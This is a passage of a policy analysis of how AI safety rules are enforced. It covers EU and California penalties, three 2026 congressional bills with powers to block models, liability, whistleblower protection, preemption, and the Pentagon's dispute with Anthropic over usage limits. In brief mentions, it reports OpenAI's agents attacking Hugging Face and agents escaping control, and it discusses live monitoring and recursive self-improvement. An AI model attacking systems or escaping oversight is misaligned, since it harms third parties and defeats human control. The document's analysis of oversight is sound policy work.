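European fines are large enough to matter to the biggest developers, and the €15 million alternative sets the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or refusing access to a model. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't fine it for failures before August. That argument wouldn't excuse inadequate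 answers to officials since then. The AI Office's investigation of the attack is still the main test of its powers.

In the United States, the most important enforcement so far has relied on older laws. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI uses the state's unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million under California's consumer laws, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A small penalty multiplied across many violations may cost a developer far more than SB 53 would.

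### Orders to fix or stop something

A corrective order is a binding instruction from a regulator to fix a specified failure. For example, a regulator might order a developer to keep its test agents off the internet until it could show that live monitoring worked. Such orders are useful when a fine would come too late or be too small. Violations are also easier to detect because the regulator knows exactly what to check, and it can impose a further penalty for each day the company disobeys.

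In the EU, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses. SB 53 gives no California agency the power to direct developers in this way. The attorney general has to persuade a court to do it, as the state is trying to do in its OpenAI case, where it wants an injunction as well as penalties.

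Officials who lack a suitable power may improvise. Bullock argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models in June showed that the government had been caught by surprise. It relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Acting this way would be a serious problem even if the danger justified the decision. A statute could specify what evidence officials need, who signs the order, how long it lasts and how the company can appeal.

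Officials cannot recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it, or any model that a foreign intelligence service has stolen. A power that applied only after public release would also not cover dangerous behaviour inside the company, where OpenAI's agents caused trouble. Officials would therefore need the power to stop internal use and, in extreme cases, training.

### Three bills in Congress

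By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills that would give the government such a power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws.

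| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations, assigned by the government | Government staff working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
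| Federal safety standards | None that are binding | Binding | A model needs approval |
| Release | The company decides, but the government can block a dangerous model | The model must meet the standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | The company must wait for a licence |

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with four colleagues, as a compromise between the parties. That version already included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. Obernolte hasn't joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

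The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding safety standards, so officials who wanted to stop a release would have to show that the model was dangerous, which could be hard to do quickly. If a standard required a developer's monitoring to catch 99% of a fixed set of simulated attacks, officials could instead point to a result of 92%. But a standard written in 2027 might test for the wrong attacks by 2028.

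Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally and again before release. CAISI could limit how quickly a developer increased its models' capabilities, or the resources it put into building them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. No other American proposal described here would give officials that much control over development.

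*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties and officials could use the emergency power against a "serious and immediate danger". The commerce secretary would get this power almost at once, but most of the bill, including most requirements for companies, would take effect 18 months after it became law. CAISI would need much of that time to hire evaluators and write standards. Until then, the government could respond to an emergency but would have few new ways to detect one.

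Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalising what the Trump administration already does. The bill could improve on current practice if it gave companies published criteria and a right to appeal. It would also make private verifiers critical, because a poor evaluation could get a dangerous model licensed or delay a safe one.

Access to evidence matters at least as much as the power to refuse approval. In the earlier example, SAFE's embedded evaluators would have the best chance of seeing the withheld test result, because they would work where the company's staff recorded it. Under MONITOR, the model couldn't be sold without approval, but a verifier who didn't know about the result might recommend approving the model.

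The bills have little time left, because any that haven't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy text came out on 2 December as a discussion draft, and Schiff's bill followed a day later, according to congressional releases carried by Targeted News Service. If they expire, their sponsors would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control, and would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

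Some Republicans support a power to stop models. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he favoured a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Senate negotiators had considered a similar power in September, along with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

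Anthropic has sent lawmakers its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the government could block a model only if at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency that could do so. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. In June, by contrast, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse releases.

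A high threshold would protect companies from officials who use safety as a pretext. But officials might have to establish the scale of a possible disaster while still learning what a model could do. The Medicare and Hugging Face attacks fell far below this threshold. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

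### Paying for harm

Victims can also sue, without waiting for a regulator to act. Under tort law, a person or company harmed by a developer's carelessness can claim compensation, so the developer pays more when it causes more damage. Legislators don't need to predict every danger, because a court can decide afterwards whether the developer took reasonable care.

Victims may find it difficult to prove that an AI developer was careless. A hospital might know that an AI agent shut down its computers but not whose agent it was. Even if the hospital could identify the developer, the developer would hold most of the evidence, and there are few settled practices to judge its conduct against. If a criminal had used the model, the developer would argue that the criminal caused the harm.

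The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If this means liability without proof of carelessness, Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's agents broke in and what damage they did. Developers would then have a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of. In October, a House Democrat published a separate draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

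A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Dean Ball proposes one for certified developers. It would cover only misuse by other people, so it could coexist with the SAFE AI Act's liability rule for unintended actions. A legislature might therefore be strict with developers when their agents escape and more lenient when criminals trick their chatbots.

Supporters of safe harbours usually argue that they encourage companies to accept oversight and make clear what companies have to do. But once a company has met the conditions, immunity takes away much of its reason to do more, even if its engineers know that the conditions are out of date. In ordinary negligence cases, American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still find that it should have done more. This seems a sensible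 rule for AI, because any standard will soon be out of date.

OpenAI's June plan accepts liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket safe harbour. Khan's commentary on the plan calls liability the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, but notes that OpenAI states it only as a single principle. Congress would still have to decide which harms count as severe, how careful a developer must be and who has to prove what.

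Liability also becomes less effective as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1.3 billion and it will underinvest in safety. Compulsory insurance can help, although insurers can pay only so much too. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, in return for a cap on what they owe. Compensation is no substitute for preventing the worst AI disasters, especially since they might leave nobody to sue or to pay.

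### Employees who report problems

All of these consequences depend on someone discovering the violation. In the invented example, if employees' reports raised the chance of paying a $1.095 billion fine from 10% to 50%, the expected cost would rise from $110 million to $548 million. Protecting whistleblowers can therefore raise the expected cost of a violation as much as a much larger fine would.

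SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe even if the company hasn't broken a law. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists, so an employee who told a newspaper about a withheld test result might have no protection under SB 53. An accountant who noticed that the safety team's computing budget had vanished might also have none, because accountants may not count as working on that risk. FPF notes that California and Illinois also require developers to tell covered employees about their rights and to offer an anonymous internal way to report.

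The Great American AI Act draft would protect employees of more companies but fewer kinds of disclosure. Bullock criticises it for covering only reports of federal law violations by a company, which California law already protects. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Because the field has few binding rules, a developer could train a model that its own staff considered dangerous without breaking any federal law, and the draft would not protect an employee who warned the government.

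Legal protection may also not reassure employees. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, one of whom said they were "fired for prioritizing safety" over the company's short-term interests. That employee's account doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But potential whistleblowers have to consider the risk of such a dispute, because winning a retaliation case years later won't necessarily restore a career in an industry with only a few large employers.

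Financial regulators also pay for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties in a case exceed $1 million. A similar award from a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, which may not be enough to persuade a well-paid AI researcher to come forward. An award from the invented company's $1.095 billion fine would be at least $109.5 million. An award that large could encourage weak or strategic reports as well as good ones, so legislators might want to cap awards.

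### When a company breaks a public promise

A voluntary pledge can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against a company that deceives consumers, including about safety. They have an easier case when the company described what it was already doing, as in "We monitor every test," because the statement was either true or false when the company made it. A promise such as "We will hire an auditor by December" is harder to prosecute, because the company may have meant it at the time and failed later. The White House accord consists mostly of promises about the future.

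The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order that forbids further deception, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. Facebook agreed to an order about users' privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. The fine came seven years after the order, and a frontier developer would have replaced its models many times in that period.

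State attorneys general may move faster. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, using New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta as a template. With a template, each state doesn't have to invent a legal theory, and several offices can share the cost of experts. These lawsuits work well for harms to customers but less well for a secret risk from an unreleased model, unless the company has made misleading public claims about it.

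Securities law gives investors a similar right to honest information. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, it can face the same kind of case if it makes false statements about safety, or omits enough to mislead, on a subject that matters to investors.

Securities law protects an AI company's shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of everyone exposed to its models. For example, if Anthropic repeated its August statement about how much AI was speeding up its research, a shareholder could ask whether it should have included its private estimate, a factor of just below two. But a shareholder who sues for damages normally has to show a financial loss, and news of faster progress might well raise the share price.

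### Should federal law replace state law?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, and both are called preemption. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident but allowed stricter state rules, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If Congress barred stricter state rules, companies would have 15 days everywhere.

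Supporters of a single national rule want to avoid a patchwork of requirements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this was a purpose of the July FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors wanted uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Obernolte and Trahan had argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a clear national framework could protect Americans while supporting innovation. A single rule also has a democratic argument in its favor, because when a developer changes a model to satisfy California, people in Utah get the same model without having voted for California's legislators.

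The patchwork of state laws is not yet very burdensome for frontier developers, because the three laws are similar enough that a company can comply with them all by following the strictest deadline. But the states may diverge. In November, Hashim and colleagues reported that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. If other states copied the idea with different technical requirements, several sets of monitors could ask a developer for different changes to the same model.

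A better argument for federal rules is the federal government's capacity. Bullock notes that it has far more expertise and money than any state, and argues that nobody else can realistically take on complex national security work. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times what it now receives. It would also let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a short, general framework. Federal officials could reject such a document, but California can do little about it.

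Opponents of preemption may accept all of this and still worry that Congress will replace state protections with something weaker, or with nothing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups urged Senate leaders in September to set a strong federal floor and let states go beyond it. States have also supplied many of the ideas for federal legislation. Bullock observes that parts of the June draft repeat SB 53 almost word for word, so a ban on state experiments could leave Congress with fewer examples to draw on in future bills.

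For three years, that draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Much of the dispute over the draft concerned the quoted phrase, which some commentators thought covered only the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubts that a court would read it so narrowly, because the phrase has no precedent in preemption law and the draft defines development to include testing a model before release. In FPF's example, a state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a rule requiring them to train or test chatbots differently might be displaced.

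The draft exempted generally applicable laws, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably have gone ahead. SB 53's duties to publish a framework and report incidents would have been much more vulnerable.

Bullock concludes that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but would accept one-to-one preemption, in which a federal audit rule replaces only state audit rules. The July FRONTIER Act came closer to that approach. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while generally leaving states to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

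Federal proposals have become less restrictive of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft proposed a narrower restriction lasting three years, and the three bills of late 2026 would preserve stronger state laws entirely. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, says the SAFE AI Act leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

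Dropping preemption could make a federal law harder to pass, though. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and some Republicans and companies may see little reason to support new federal duties if they get no relief from state ones. As a compromise, the law could displace each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force. Companies would eventually have one set of rules, and state rules would stay in place if the federal ones were delayed. Under the SAFE AI Act's timetable, for example, California could keep enforcing its law for at least the first 18 months.

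## When the government is customer, promoter and regulator

If federal rules replace state ones, most oversight of American developers will fall to a government that also buys their models and wants the companies to outpace foreign rivals. These roles conflict because a customer wants a capable product with few restrictions, a promoter wants it on the market quickly, and a regulator must be able to refuse. Officials who do all three should have to explain their choices to somebody, as the companies should.

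### One government, several interests

Under the June 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to go through the government's review. The NSA also uses such models. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites news reports that the agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos in about April. For reasons that have little to do with public safety, an agency in this position might hurry a useful model through its review, or it might prefer that few people outside government have the model.

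A single official can face the same conflict. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, negotiated with Anthropic over its military contract and then wrote the memo that called the company a security risk. He is also due to build the Super Intelligence Force's incident reporting system. A company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon may hesitate to report incidents frankly.

The four questions about accountability are harder to answer for a state than for a company. Several agencies may share a decision that the White House has shaped. They answer to courts, Congress, auditors and voters. A court can judge whether officials followed a statute, but the government has published no standard for when it should hold back a model or how it should use one. Officials who make the wrong decision may lose a lawsuit, part of their budget or their jobs, though taxpayers usually pay any compensation.

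### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has separated promotion from regulation before, in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging it and protecting the public from its dangers. The commission, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme, paid for research, helped utilities build demonstration reactors and licensed those reactors.

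In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its water. Some government experts testified that they doubted the evidence for these systems, and critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work between two agencies, which meant regulators no longer reported to people whose success depended on building more reactors. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research, promotion and weapons.

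The split did not change the regulators' habits at once, because many of the regulators had come from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The split also left the government's weapons plants under the Department of Energy, which both ran them and supervised their safety. Congress did not create an outside safety board for the plants until 1988, and that board can recommend changes but not order them.

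More recent critics make the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but not for useful reactors that nobody builds. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

A similar split for AI might relieve CAISI of its task of resisting foreign regulation and protect it from political pressure. This would probably help. But the weapons plants are a worrying precedent, because a civilian AI regulator might have little say over military uses. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

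### What a contract can do

Where no regulator has authority, a contract may be the main check on how a company behaves or how officials use its model. It can give the government the right to inspect records and test the product. Federal agencies can usually end a contract whenever it suits the government, and can claim compensation if the supplier defaults. Large agencies also have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can investigate the supplier and the officials managing the contract.

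A company that lies to get paid also risks a suit under the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its losses plus penalties, and a whistleblower who brings a successful case generally keeps 15% to 30% of the money. Suppose a developer collects $20 million after certifying that it monitors its model for attacks, but never turns the monitoring on. If the government lost the full amount, the company could owe $60 million plus penalties, and an employee who brought the case could receive at least $9 million.

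A friendly relationship between the agency and the company can weaken lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false statement violates the Act only if it matters to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about a breach and paid anyway, that is strong evidence that the breach didn't matter. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's case.

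These tools mainly protect the government from its supplier. A limit on how the government may use a model protects other people, such as citizens whom an agency might want to watch. Those people usually can't enforce the contract and may not know what it contains. The government and the supplier negotiate the limit in private and can remove it the same way. The supplier could enforce it, but may have no way of discovering a breach. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so its usage policy depended largely on the Pentagon's good faith.

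### What the Pentagon's contracts allow

In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The full contracts remain unpublished, but court documents describe Anthropic's terms, OpenAI published extracts from its agreement in February and March, and The Information reported some of Google's terms in April.

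| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses allowed by a special policy, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight |
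| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with existing law | Not intended for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |

Anthropic's limits were the firmest because they did not depend on what the law or the Pentagon's own policy required. OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to rules the Pentagon must already follow. OpenAI says the agreement would hold the Pentagon to those rules even if it later relaxed them. That would be a real protection, but outsiders would need the full text to check it. As reported, Google's agreement states what the parties intend and gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

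OpenAI also promised technical safeguards and a role for its own staff. In an internal memo that later leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Amodei was not neutral, since he ran a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business. But outsiders cannot determine whether he was right without the contract and some record of how the safeguards work.

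### The Anthropic dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's restrictions did not seem to trouble officials at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those restrictions were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but wanted to keep those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

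On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk or compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing some six months to make the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

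The Pentagon made its formal decisions on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why the Pentagon would want a quick deal with a supplier it believed might sabotage its systems. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that officials could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

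Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions, including one designation, on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation, which continued to shut Anthropic out of defence contracts. According to MeriTalk, the court reasoned that Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would mean judges managing the supply of vital technology during a war.

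### Two rulings on the same events

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The orders of 27 February and a designation under a 2010 military procurement law | An exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
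| Why the government acted | Largely because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, because officials gave it no chance to respond first | Yes, because it could respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Both courts could be right about the statutes. The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The 2018 law also covers the risk that any person will "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition.

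The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that the company meant well but considered motive irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" more narrowly because it appeared in a list with words such as "sabotage", and thought Congress was worried about deceptive, subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

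*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could let the government use the law to coerce suppliers. Henderson similarly argued that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. This is the most troubling consequence of the ruling, because a company could accept an unwise term just to avoid exclusion, and the public would see only a voluntary contract.

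Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government offered no contrary evidence. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic still shapes every new version and that the military can't use the same model forever. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every AI developer. Lin noted the government's concession that Claude itself was no riskier than other models.

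The courts disagreed most directly about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument from timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract and acted against it only when negotiations failed. Lin observed that the restrictions had existed for just as long. The difference was that the argument had become public, and in his memo, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

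The majority's account explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why agencies with no military role had to stop too, or why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors from doing any business with the company. Lin was also reviewing those broader orders, and her finding of retaliation is more persuasive for them than for the exclusion alone. The Justice Department later gave the California court a narrower account of the government's actions, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

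On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

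### May a supplier limit lawful uses?

The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected president and Congress should decide, within the law, how the country fights. The head of an AI company is unelected and should have no more say in this than a missile maker has in choosing targets. Because there are only about five frontier developers, a restriction that all of them adopted would amount to national policy.

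There is also a practical argument that a commander under attack can't wait for Anthropic to grant an exception to one of its limits. Michael told the California court that the company had suggested the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for one. The Pentagon also worried after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

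Anthropic's best argument is that a use can be lawful and still be dangerous. If a company knows that its model can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, it should be able to refuse to sell the model for that purpose. The executive branch is also the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret legal advice. It may be legal for an agency to buy location records, for instance, even though Congress never considered what an AI could learn from millions of them. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch to one. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply have declined to buy.

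A supplier should therefore be free to set limits, and the government should be free to buy from another. Lin accepted in the ruling that the Pentagon can choose its own AI supplier. The harder cases will come when no other supplier has a comparable model, because a company that refuses to sell then has real power over public policy.

A contract is a poor way to decide how a democracy uses autonomous weapons or watches its own citizens. Anthropic's limits would have applied only to the use of its own models, and only until the next negotiation. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. A statute could bind the government whichever model it used, and officials would have to ask Congress to change it.

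### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced Anthropic to stay. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and must periodically renew most of its powers. The act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. Officials can also use loans and purchases to expand production, and can demand information from companies. The Biden administration used this last power in a 2023 order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in 2025.

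It is unclear whether the act could have removed Anthropic's restrictions. A priority order normally puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer that won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude and that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The government could have replied that deleting two sentences from a contract does not create a new product. Its case would have been weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, because retraining would have been new work and might have led to a First Amendment challenge.

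Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since a product can be essential while its supplier is unreliable, and that is when a state most wants the power to compel. That would justify securing the supply, but not banning contractors from dealing with the company.

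Compulsion would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. The act protects companies from paying damages for actions they take to comply with an order. If the military forced a developer to provide a model for autonomous weapons and those weapons killed civilians, the victims' families would find it hard to sue either the developer or the government, which American law largely protects from claims about combat.

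### Who can check the executive?

Courts were the most effective check in the Anthropic dispute. Lin made the government produce its reasons, which consisted of one four-page memo written after the announcements of 27 February. But a court can act only when somebody has the right to sue, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security. The 2018 law requires challenges to be filed in one court within 60 days and bars other judicial review. The D.C. Circuit ruled after the 180 days that the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude had passed. In a brief, 149 former judges argued that there is no national security exception to ordinary judicial review (Gibson Dunn 2026, a summary by the law firm that filed it). No such exception formally exists, but deference can have much the same effect.

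Anthropic knew that the government had acted against it, but people who fear that an agency is using AI to watch them usually can't prove it. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that they would be targets. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the case.

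Congress can hold hearings, demand documents, refuse money and write limits into law without waiting for a lawsuit. The 2010 procurement law requires the secretary to tell certain committees about each designation and the reasons for it. Hegseth sent the letters, but they did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and Lin found nothing about this elsewhere in the record. The duty to notify achieves little if nobody on the committee insists on a proper answer. Committees may be more insistent when Democrats control them from January 2027, but members generally can't repeat in public what they learn in classified briefings. Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses to overturn a decision that the president supports.

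Public auditors can examine matters that no company or citizen would take to court, such as whether the Pentagon tested a model properly before using it. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and can follow a programme for years, but it can only recommend changes. Inspectors general work inside the agencies and have less protection. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. The defence secretary can also stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must then tell Congress why.

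Britain gives its chief auditor a stronger position. The head of the National Audit Office is an officer of the House of Commons, and ministers can't remove them without a vote of both houses of Parliament. However, the office examines how well departments spend money and may not question the merits of their policies. It could report that a military AI system was late or didn't work, but not that the government was wrong to seek one.

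Freedom of information law lets anyone request records, which makes it useful to journalists and rival companies. But some of its exemptions closely fit AI contracts, including those for classified material, internal deliberation and confidential business information. The government relied on several exemptions to withhold its framework for testing models. When the requested record is a contract, the company may want secrecy as much as the agency does, so neither has much reason to help the requester.

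Congress could avoid many of these disputes by requiring agencies to publish the limits on use in their AI contracts and to announce any change. Agencies could keep operational details secret from the public but share them with congressional committees and the Government Accountability Office. The Pentagon would lose little, because its enemies gain no obvious advantage from knowing that it has promised not to use a model for mass surveillance of Americans.

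## Closer partnerships, from ownership stakes to a single national project

Contracts and statutes leave frontier AI in private hands. Some proposals would instead give the state a share in owning or building it, and the most far-reaching would move the work into a single government project. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every intellectual task, though Futurism reports that he didn't think this very likely.

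### Private companies that anyone can invest in

The model with the least public control would keep AI companies private and open their ownership to investors worldwide. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more AGI companies sell shares widely, even to rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. A company could let anyone share in the profits but reserve most of the votes for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could halt development until they met its standards. In return, it would promise not to nationalize them.

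Bostrom argues that this creates "a kind of dual veto", which makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. The company can refuse to build or sell something, and the host government can forbid it. But neither veto helps if both want to go ahead, as they may when the company expects large profits and the government fears China. Refusing can also be expensive for the company, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon.

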